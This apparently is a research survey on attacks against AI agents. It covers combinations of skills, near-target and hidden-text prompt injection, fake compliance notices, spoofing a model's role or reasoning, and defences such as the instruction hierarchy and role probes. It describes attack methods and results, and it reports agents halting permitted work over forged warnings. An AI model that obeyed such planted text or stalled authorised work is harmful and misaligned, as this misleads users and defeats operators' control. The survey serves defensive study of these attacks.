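*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) extends the argument to approval lists. Suppose two agents were safe together exactly when both were on a certain list. Agents A1 and A2 each hold half of a different dangerous program, and B1 and B2 hold the matching halves. A1 is safe with B2, and A2 is safe with B1, because their halves do not match, so all four must be on the list. But A1 and B1 are dangerous together, so no such list can exist. A stricter list could leave out both B agents, but it would also forbid the safe pairs.

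These proofs show that dangerous combinations can exist, but not that they are common. Zhou and colleagues searched 4,000 public skills and chose 560 pairs that seemed capable of one of eight kinds of attack. About 98% of the chosen skills passed each of three security scanners. Without changes to the skills, the pairs produced the intended harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. However, the prompts included hints that helped the agent connect the two skills, so some of the harm came from the prompts.

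Other experiments give conflicting results on how much the combination itself matters. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports almost no risk from single skills in one type of test, but attack success above 33% when an agent used them together. In a control experiment in *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), compliance was highest, at 17 of 18, with no skills installed. The model's own tendency to comply seems to have mattered more there than the particular pair of skills.

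#### Helpful skills and harmful requests

A harmless skill can also make an agent more dangerous when the user's request is already harmful. In one example from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, an agent was asked to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognised the danger and refused. With a skill that contained only general guidance, it still recognised the risk but put the phone in and turned the microwave on.

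The researchers tested five fairly small models on three benchmarks covering online tasks, computer use and simulated housework. They ran each request once without skills and once with the three most relevant skills from a collection written for legitimate tasks. The skills raised the success rate on harmless requests by an average of 10.3 percentage points. On harmful requests, they raised the share of runs in which the agent took at least one prohibited action by the same amount, from 43.1% to 53.4%. This share rose for every model on all three benchmarks.

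A longer prompt does not explain the increase. The rate was 43.4% with randomly chosen skills from the same collection and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. The step-by-step instructions seem to cause much of the effect. Removing them from the skills given to one model, Qwen3-30B, lowered its rate by 7.7 to 19.4 points, depending on the benchmark. Editing the skills for 100 rounds, with edits selected only for better performance on harmless tasks, raised by 4.9 points the share of harmful requests on which agents took prohibited actions.

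It is less clear whether the skills made agents more willing to do harm or just more able. The researchers counted a run as safe if it contained no prohibited action, whether the agent refused or tried and failed. So an agent that wanted to comply but could not work the tools would look safe until it was given a skill that covered them. The phone example involves willingness, but the averages don't separate willingness from ability. Both matter to whoever deploys the agent, though they call for different remedies. Checking each proposed action before it runs can help with either, and it reduced violations in this study.

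Of 151 paired runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of the 165 that were unsafe without skills became safe. In 24 of the 50, the agent took a prohibited action but never achieved the harmful goal, so counting only completed attacks would have missed these cases.

### Safe concepts in one image

An image prompt can contain every element of a harmful image and still get past a filter that checks each concept separately. A picture of a syringe is normally harmless, and so is one of white powder, but together they suggest drug use. A person looking at the finished picture could see the harm, so it lies in the content of the whole image and not in any one object.

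Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, collected 51 such pairs and tested 13 image generators. They needed to distinguish models that avoid harmful combinations from models that cannot draw two concepts together, so they used two defence rates. Let *a* be the share of images that show both concepts, and *b* the share that show both and have a harmful meaning. The overall defence rate is 1 − *b*, and the rate among images that show both concepts is 1 − *b*/*a*.

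Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, drew both concepts for 48.6% of the prompts and produced a harmful image for 41.5%. It seemed to avoid harm on the other 58.5%, but only 14.7% of the images that showed both concepts were harmless. FLUX.1, a newer model, drew both concepts 99.4% of the time, and only 0.9% of those images were harmless. The older model's apparent safety came mostly from failing to follow the prompt.

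FLUX.1's result was close to guaranteed, however, because the researchers had used its images to choose the prompts, keeping those that produced the right concepts and the intended harmful meaning. The other nine text-only models provide fairer evidence, and none exceeded 14.7% on the second measure. A language model also wrote the prompts under instructions to bring out the harmful meaning, so the experiment shows that generators will draw these scenes when asked, but not how often an ordinary prompt with the same two objects would produce one.

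Stable Diffusion's own safety filter caught none of FLUX.1's harmful images, and the best existing image filter caught 52.9%. An existing filter that reads the prompt caught 83.1%, but its published precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 35% of the safe examples. The researchers also tried removing particular concepts from a model. The most effective method raised the overall defence rate on ten of the pairs from 22.8% to 44.6%, but it reduced the model's success at drawing unrelated concepts from 88.5% to 71.4%.

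Training filters on these combinations worked better, especially for pairs included in the training. One filter's detection rate rose from 21.5% to 90.6% when the training and test images included the same pairs. On new pairs it detected 68.3%, and its overall score implies that about half of its alarms were false. Some of what it learned transferred to new pairs, but a filter trained this way would still need updating as people attach new meanings to ordinary objects.

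## Tool outputs that are obeyed as commands

A prompt injection can work with a single sentence if an agent treats it as an order. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves an instruction where the agent is likely to read it, rather than sending it to the agent, and waits for a user to set a task that leads the agent there.

### How information becomes a command

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a banking task in which a user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment to an account, for the amount the user usually pays for Spotify. The model calls the tool that lists recent transactions, and the harness runs the call and adds the list to the context window. One entry is a small incoming payment from a stranger. In the subject field, where people normally write things like "rent", the stranger has written an instruction about the new payment. The model's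 next tool call should schedule a payment of 50 for 1 April. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it schedules 51 instead, and the harness carries out the call with the user's permissions.

The subject field accurately records what the stranger wrote, and the agent had to read the list to do its job. The failure comes at the last step, when the model treats the text as a command and uses it to set the amount, which the user's request had already settled. No part of the system detects this change in the text's role, and the bank receives a valid order from its customer's authorised agent.

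Gong and colleagues write the agent's input as a pair (t, u), where t contains the instructions from the user and developer and u contains the outside text. The attacker can add to u, turning it into u′, but cannot change t. An attack succeeds if the outcome f(t, u′) includes the violation the attacker wanted and f(t, u) does not. The second condition keeps the agent's ordinary mistakes from counting as successful attacks.

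Users often want agents to act on something in u, which is a problem for the simple defence of forbidding it. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, give the example of a document that contains an order to send a report to some address. The agent should obey the order if the user wants the document's instructions carried out, but only mention it if the user wants a summary. The order has the same placement in both cases, so the right response depends on the user's request.

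### The sixth problem

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested whether a document could expand the task a user had set. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version also contained text that was invisible on the page but that software could extract from the PDF. Some of this text was addressed to AI systems, including requests to identify the model and provide a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. The hidden text also included a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0.

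Howard gave each version to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a new session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the problems printed on the ordinary quiz. When given the altered version, they also solved the sixth problem correctly and noted that it was missing from the printed quiz. Neither reproduced the phrase from the film, supplied the signature or visibly identified itself. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to AI as document content rather than instructions, but it still solved the sixth problem.

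The user had asked for answers to a five-problem quiz, but hidden text in the file lengthened the assignment. A content filter would not catch this, because a quadratic equation is harmless in itself.

How serious this was is debatable. A teacher who asks for a complete answer sheet might want everything in the file, and because both assistants mentioned the discrepancy, the teacher could delete the extra answer. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the experiment can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Still, both assistants ignored hidden requests that were plainly meant for an AI but accepted one that looked like part of their task.

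### Instructions close to the user's task

Gong and colleagues tested a similar weakness on a much larger scale. Many benchmarks plant instructions that are clearly unrelated to the user's task, such as an order to change a password during a request about payments. An agent might reject those but accept an instruction that slightly changes its current task. Gong and colleagues call this *near-target* prompt injection. For example, if a user wants an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m., the planted instruction might change the time to 11 a.m.

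Their benchmark, NTBench, includes 1,399 tasks in which a model uses a document to answer a question, write a summary or continue some code. For each task, a language model saw an acceptable answer and then wrote three instructions meant to produce an incorrect answer and three meant to produce a harmful one. The researchers compared these with three instructions from an existing collection that had goals such as advertising a product. They inserted one instruction at a time, in plain words, at a random place in the document. Six of the seven models had a system message that marked text from tools as untrusted. The seventh, Meta-SecAlign-70B, received the document in a separate untrusted role.

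| Model | Unrelated goal, three attempts | Incorrect answer, one attempt | Incorrect answer, three attempts | Harmful answer, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 3.7% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 7.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 15.2% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 16.4% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 17.8% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
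| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 27.1% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

For every model, a single attempt to elicit an incorrect answer succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated goal. Meta-SecAlign-70B's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. Its low attack success rate for unrelated goals suggests the training worked, but perhaps mainly by teaching the model to reject instructions that look out of place.

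Gong and colleagues also ran agent tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. With three attempts, unrelated instructions succeeded at most 6.3% of the time. Instructions aimed at an incorrect action or answer succeeded between 7.5% and 43.4% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

However, the model that wrote the simulated attackers' instructions was given the user's request, the relevant material and an acceptable answer, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually has to guess what visiting agents will be doing. The comparison on agent tasks is also uneven. A near-target attack aimed at a tool call counted as successful once the agent called the right tool with the right values, while an unrelated attack had to pass the benchmark's own check on the simulated environment.

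Some of the errors were also minor. Scheduling a payment for 2 April instead of 1 April counted as an error, but an attacker who wants the user's money gains nothing from it. Three experts reviewed a sample of 600 targets, and the majority agreed that 87% to 98% were incorrect or harmful, depending on the group, so a few were not errors. Gong and colleagues caution that they have not shown that an attacker with a fixed goal would do better by staying close to the user's task. Their results do show that an agent's resistance to unrelated instructions is a poor guide to its resistance to related ones.

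### False values and false requirements

Chang and colleagues distinguish injections that change which tools an agent uses from those that change only what it writes or the values it passes to the tools. The altered bank payment belongs to the second group, because the agent calls the correct tool with the wrong amount. A safeguard that checks only whether the agent may schedule payments would let it through.

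An attacker may not need to include an instruction. A page with a false price or account number can mislead an agent that is doing what the user asked. Strictly speaking, this is misinformation rather than prompt injection, because the agent does not treat the text as an order. A system that perfectly separated instructions from data could still act on the false information.

A false claim about what the task requires falls somewhere in between. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. The prompt included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, a privacy policy on sharing them, and an untrusted memo that presented these details as necessary for the job. In 40 of the 90 sessions where the policy restricted the details, the model put at least one protected value into its tool call.

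Stricter policies helped some models more than others. Under the strictest one, two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while three Claude configurations disclosed protected details in 8 of 18 sessions. The samples are small, and the researchers recorded the proposed calls without sending them. But the experiment isolates a problem that access controls cannot solve. The model was allowed to see the customer's income but not to send it to that recipient, and the memo obscured that distinction.

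### Instructions split across sources

An attacker can also split an instruction between sources. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to investigate a software problem. The agent finds a web page with instructions to share its working files within the user's own computer, which programmers often do for good reasons, and to visit a second page. The second page contains an instruction to make the shared files accessible from the internet. A filter that checks each page separately may pass both.

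This works much like a mosaic prompt, but the user is the victim, and the agent combines the pieces while doing authorised work. The attacker also has less control, because the agent has to come across both pages.

Some injected instructions take effect only under a condition, such as when the user asks to pay a particular invoice. Some defences test a document by giving an agent a dummy task and checking whether the document changes its behaviour. If the dummy task does not meet the condition, the test can miss the attack. An injection may also get the agent to save an instruction in its memory for later sessions.

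Existing benchmarks cover these types of attack unevenly. Chang and colleagues classified attacks by nine properties, including whether the instruction is visible, split or conditional, and examined nine benchmarks. They found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of the benchmarks. A low attack success rate on one benchmark may therefore reflect a narrow selection of attacks.

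### Warnings that stop legitimate work

Some attackers may want an agent to do nothing. For instance, a competitor could hold up a company's orders, or someone under investigation could keep a document from reaching the investigators.

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added a fake compliance notice to material that an agent would read during a task, such as a file. The notice announced an urgent hold, but the company's official records still permitted the work, so the agent should have gone ahead after any necessary checks. Xiao ran each of 51 tasks with and without the notice and counted an attack as successful if the agent completed only the version without it.

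| Model | Attack success, ordinary prompt | Attack success, caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Telling the models to put caution first, which might seem a sensible defense against prompt injection, made all three easier to stop. The change was largest for Gemini, which had been the hardest to stop with the ordinary prompt. Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that contained no notice under both prompts, so a developer who tested the cautious prompt only on ordinary work would have seen no drop in performance. GPT-5.4's completion rate on those tasks fell from 88% to 71%, so the prompt also made it less useful when nobody was attacking.

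The models may have been reacting partly to alarming language. In seven tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold either as an explicit warning or as plain facts. The hold was real this time, so the agent should have stopped in both cases. DeepSeek stopped every time for the warning and never for the facts. GPT-5.4 stopped 95% of the time for the warning and 48% for the facts, and Gemini stopped 43% and 14% of the time. Seven tasks is a small sample, and the pattern did not consistently reappear in a second set of tasks about publishing documents. If the effect is real, attackers can stop legitimate work by using strong language, and agents can overlook genuine risks that are described plainly.

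Xiao labelled text by how far the agent should trust its source and told the agent to check warnings against official records or the underlying material. On 15 document tasks with a fake notice, this raised completion from 27% under the cautious prompt to 100% for DeepSeek, 13% to 100% for Gemini and 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging the labels had little effect on these tasks, and in the transcripts, agents checked the official records. When Xiao changed the records themselves to prohibit the work, the agents correctly stopped in at least 93% of cases.

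This approach was less effective on the publishing tasks, where it raised GPT-5.4's completion only from 31% to 38%. Xiao also supplied the correct labels, which a working system would have to produce and protect.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake. According to 鲍's article on a Chinese news site, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI found that its models sometimes treated obstacles in a safety test as prompt injections. Training models to distrust what they read could make this mistake more common.

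### Attacks found in 2026

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns on the public web that the security company Zscaler described in July. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings and put instructions for AI agents in parts of the page that people do not see.

Attackers disguised one site as the documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error and directed payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. Coding agents sometimes need paid services, so the purchase could look like part of the job. Zscaler tested the site on its own agent with 26 models, and four, including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the payment.

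The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and in hidden text named itself as the authoritative one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, the fake fooled none of the models.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that in October Barracuda, another security company, described a phishing email aimed at both a person and the person's AI assistant. The person would see an ordinary-looking internal message with a password-protected attachment. Hidden text could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email with a hidden instruction for the assistant to add a fake priority task about changing a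 supplier's payment details, and a CV with a hidden instruction to rate the candidate 10 out of 10.

These reports show that attackers are trying prompt injection outside the laboratory, but not how often it works. The four payments took place in Zscaler's own sandbox, Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign, and neither of Mascellino's articles identifies anyone who lost money through their agent. Both companies also sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise the threat.

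### Success rates and repeated attempts

Developers publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model resists prompt injection much better than Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the model as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

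Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. It also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) reports robustness scores against indirect prompt injection of 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. If these scores are the share of attacks that failed, about 3% and 4% succeeded. The document does not give the number of attempts, so its scores cannot be compared with Anthropic's.

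Even with zero successes against browser agents, the true attack success rate on similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence, if the 129 scenarios were independent. Results can also depend heavily on the attack, and they depend on the setting in which the model works. Gong and colleagues got incorrect answers from the same model, Opus 5, on 19.2% of their document tasks, using three attempts and low reasoning effort. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards.

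A low success rate per attempt can still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the chance is about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that resists one attack in a given situation is more likely to resist the next. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula, which assumes independence, would have predicted 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. For Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The formula therefore overstates the danger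 to any one target, but repeated attempts are still clearly more likely to succeed than a single one.

The calculation is simpler for the many attackers who do not care which target they hit. Their expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 100,000 agents read a malicious page and 1% of them obey it, the attacker gets 1,000 successes from one piece of text. At $3 each, the fake licence keys would bring in $3,000.

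In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic found that improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% when the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Across the same 100,000 agents, that would mean 1,400 successful attacks instead of 8,000. Anthropic considers a 1% rate a meaningful risk.

Attackers can also test their text on publicly available models and publish only what works best. Banning accounts slows down distillation but does little against a malicious page, because the agents that read the page belong to the victims.

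## How a model judges who is speaking

When an agent obeys an instruction planted in a web page, it treats the page as having its user's authority. The harness has already marked the page as tool output, so the model could in principle tell the page from the user. Developers train models to make this distinction, and the training helps. But experiments from 2026 suggest that models also judge who is speaking by how text sounds and where it appears, and attackers can often control both.

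### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. They proposed ranking the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above text from tools. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for $1.

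To teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues took a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it across levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. The trained model was up to 63% more robust to attacks than a copy trained without these examples. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, such as jailbreaks. However, it refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks.

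The training data treated every instruction on a web page as illegitimate, including any that the user might want carried out.

OpenAI, where Wallace and colleagues worked, later split the top level in two, so that its own system messages outrank those of outside developers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, expresses the ranking as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the system message. Then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that intersection is empty, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the user's instruction has no effect.

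This procedure resolves conflicts between instructions, but it does not determine whether a source may give instructions. An instruction on a web page to email a stranger does not conflict with a user's request for a summary, because an agent can do both. Read literally, the procedure would allow the web page's instruction. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as conflicting. But Howard's sixth algebra problem was related to the user's task and did not conflict with it, so neither version clearly covers it.

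### Training against an attacker

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions. The tasks, such as avoiding a forbidden word, had answers that a short program could check. Because the tasks were easy, a model that failed one had probably followed the wrong instruction. During training, a second model wrote the conflicting instructions, tried them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them.

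Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On an internal test of prompt injection, it rose from 44% to 100%, but the attacks were fixed in advance. In a better test, 127 people were paid to break the models and could revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per assignment against the trained one (52, compared with 33).

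When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate still kept climbing. The defensive training also made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

This kind of training also makes a harness's mistakes more serious. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, a model that has learned to trust privileged tags will be more influenced by whatever text the harness puts inside them.

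### How much the role itself matters

Models differ greatly in how well they follow the hierarchy. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions in *IH-Benchmark*. On average, the models followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user over tool output only 69.6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every conflicting instruction in tool output, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of them.

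The models were better at protecting confidential information from tool output (80.3%) than at keeping to the right language or format (49.8%). A model that relied only on the instruction's source would do equally well at both. So some of the resistance probably comes from recognising dangerous actions, which would also explain why near-target injections work better than unrelated ones.

A model may follow a system message over a conflicting user message because of its role, or because it comes first and usually sounds official. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, separated these effects by giving eight models pairs of contradictory instructions, mostly about format and style. They put either one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, or both in the user message. The system role made Gemma-4-31B follow an instruction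 45 percentage points more often and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often, but it made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of instructions fixed and varied how they were presented to 14 open-weight models. The models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later messages, all the Qwen models followed the later messages most of the time.

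Laddha and colleagues tested tasks in which the model had to choose a tool or a place to write a file. They labelled a policy as coming from the operator, then put the same labelled text either in the real system or developer message or in a user message. Surprisingly, every model in every setting followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer message, by 6 to 49 points. When the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 3% of replies, so a user would seldom find out that the model had ignored the other instruction.

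Other irrelevant features have smaller effects. According to *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by an average of 3 points.

### Position, channel, source and tone

In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) made a similar separation for factual claims. Ni took 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered reliably and added a note naming a wrong answer. Without a note, the model got about 1% wrong.

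A note with no argument caused the most errors when it came last, after the answer options: 21.7% of questions, compared with 10.9% when it was at the end of the system message. A note with a false argument caused more errors when it came before the question (67.2%) than after the options (40.4%).

To isolate the effect of the channel, Ni moved the note from the end of the system message to the top of the user message, which hardly changes its position. Errors rose by 3.4 points without an argument and 5.6 points with one. So the model gave the note slightly less weight in the system message, which is supposed to be the more privileged channel.

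The named source mattered more. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 percentage points when the note gave no argument and 25 when it gave one. An assertive tone raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively, compared with a tentative one. The error rate was 6.6% when a participant's tentative note came after the options, and 90.0% when the organiser's confident note, with a false argument, came before the question.

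Ni, Laddha and colleagues, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues all changed the input and measured the answer, so the effects they found are causal. Their experiments do not show what happens inside the models, and Ni's results come from a single model. Accepting a false fact is also different from obeying a command, although in both cases the model gives text more weight than it deserves.

### Role probes and role confusion

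A model that obeys instructions on a web page might recognise the text as tool output and follow it anyway, or mistake it for the user's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations with *role probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token (a piece of text).

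Ye and colleagues trained a probe that takes a model's activations hₜ at each token t and gives a probability for each role, such as P(reasoning | hₜ). For training data, they took passages from the web and wrapped identical copies of each in five different tags: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output. Since the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only how the tag changed the activations. In ordinary conversations, a model's private reasoning has a reasoning tag and also sounds like reasoning, so the probe could have learned either cue.

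Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

To check that this was not limited to one conversation, Ye and colleagues tested text from 200 real conversations on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. User-written text scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside tool tags. They call this *role confusion*, meaning that the model internally represents text as coming from the role it sounds like, whatever its tag.

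Position had a similar effect. The later a piece of text appeared in the input, the less it registered as system text, and inserting system tags made no difference. This could help explain why developers' instructions lose influence in long prompts.

The probe measures only one pattern in the activations, so a model with a high score may still represent the tag separately, in a way the probe does not detect.

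#### From confusion to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues tested an attack that imitates a model's private reasoning in text from a user or a web page, so that the model treats the attacker's conclusion as its own. The attack succeeded on about 60% of 313 harmful requests across six OpenAI models that otherwise refused nearly all of them. When another model rewrote the imitation to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

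This is causal evidence that the wording matters. Rewriting could also have made the argument less persuasive, but that probably isn't the main explanation, because absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). As the success rate fell, the imitations' average probe score for reasoning fell from 79% to 29%.

In a test on agents, Ye and colleagues put the same command to steal a file into web pages, using 212 different framings. They grouped 1,000 attempts by how strongly the command registered as user text before the model replied. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% of the time in the highest.

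The probe's score and the success rate are correlated, but the study doesn't show that one causes the other. The researchers changed the framing, not the internal signal, so a good framing could have raised both. The correlation still held when they controlled for which role each framing claimed. All the probe results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters with public weights, so they may not apply to the largest commercial models.

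The probes have performed less well elsewhere. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to user messages in one Qwen and one Gemma model and reports AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.822. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The adapted probes were exploratory and measured resemblance to system text, which may account for some of the difference.

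### Editing the signal

Changing an internal signal while keeping the text the same tests whether that signal affects behaviour. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) does this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another.

One experiment tested whether a probe could distinguish a command the model was asked to carry out from the same command in a note it was asked to summarise. Both versions appeared with and without quotation marks. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B, even when the link between use and quotation marks was reversed from training. A classifier that saw only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508, which is about chance. These models therefore represent a difference between a command to carry out and one that is only part of a text. However, both versions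 were user messages, so the experiment does not show that the models can tell a real user from an impostor.

Yu and colleagues paired 100 requests for the weather with 100 requests for a calculation. Just before Qwen chose a tool, they took the part of its activations in the weather run that lay along the direction separating commands from quotations, and copied it into the calculation run. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the choice of tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while copying everything except that part switched it in only 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, copying that part never switched the choice.

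This result is causal but narrow. Both runs contained genuine user requests, so the copied part did not carry a difference in authority. Yu and colleagues note that the experiment measures how sensitive the choice is to this edit and does not show how an unedited model makes the choice.

The results were weaker for real attacks. On AgentDojo tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, editing Qwen along the original role direction left the attack success rate near its baseline of 34.6%. A different direction, calculated by comparing successful and failed attacks in the same setting, lowered the rate to 21.2%. The same approach lowered Llama's rate from 32.5% to 19.5%, but it did not help against attacks adapted to the defence. Directions learned from tool outputs did little against attacks through memory.

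Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap between reading a signal and controlling behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe predicted which of two conflicting instructions would win with 97% accuracy. Pushing the activations along an average of four such probes raised the model's compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, but the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. They tested this on four conflicts about format and style, and it is unclear whether the method would work when safety is at stake.

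### Does training create a usable boundary?

Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal representations). They think models resist injections mostly by memorising what attacks look like.

That is too strong as a description of behaviour. The system role has a large effect in Gemma-4-31B, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on McCauley and colleagues' tool conflicts. GPT-5-Mini's training also helped against people who kept revising their attacks, and against a type of fake system message absent from its training. Memorising particular phrases would not easily explain these improvements.

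A boundary between roles that works in most tests can still fail when an attacker imitates the right cues. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes content cues, such as a user's style, from structural cues, the markers that separate messages. In principle, structure should settle who is speaking, because the software reserves special tokens for the real markers and encodes any typed imitation as ordinary text. A very small network could keep track of roles by finding the last real marker.

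Edelman and colleagues added text imitating both cues to AgentDojo's tool outputs. They compared how often models carried out malicious tasks requested in this text with how often models did so when the user made the request.

| Model | Request from the user | Planted imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
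| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

Four of the six models complied with the imitation about as often as with the user, so most of their refusals were probably reactions to the task rather than its source. The test favoured the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool output, whereas some real tools remove suspicious characters.

A further experiment on Qwen3.5-27B provides the most direct evidence about training. The model had to classify whether a given message came from a tool, and at first both misleading content and fake markers fooled it completely. Edelman and colleagues then trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist fake markers. Each copy did very well on new examples of the trick it was trained on, but the copy trained on fake markers was still fooled by misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content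 improved slightly on a few fake markers, reaching at most 36.2% accuracy, but did not improve on imitations of Qwen's own format.

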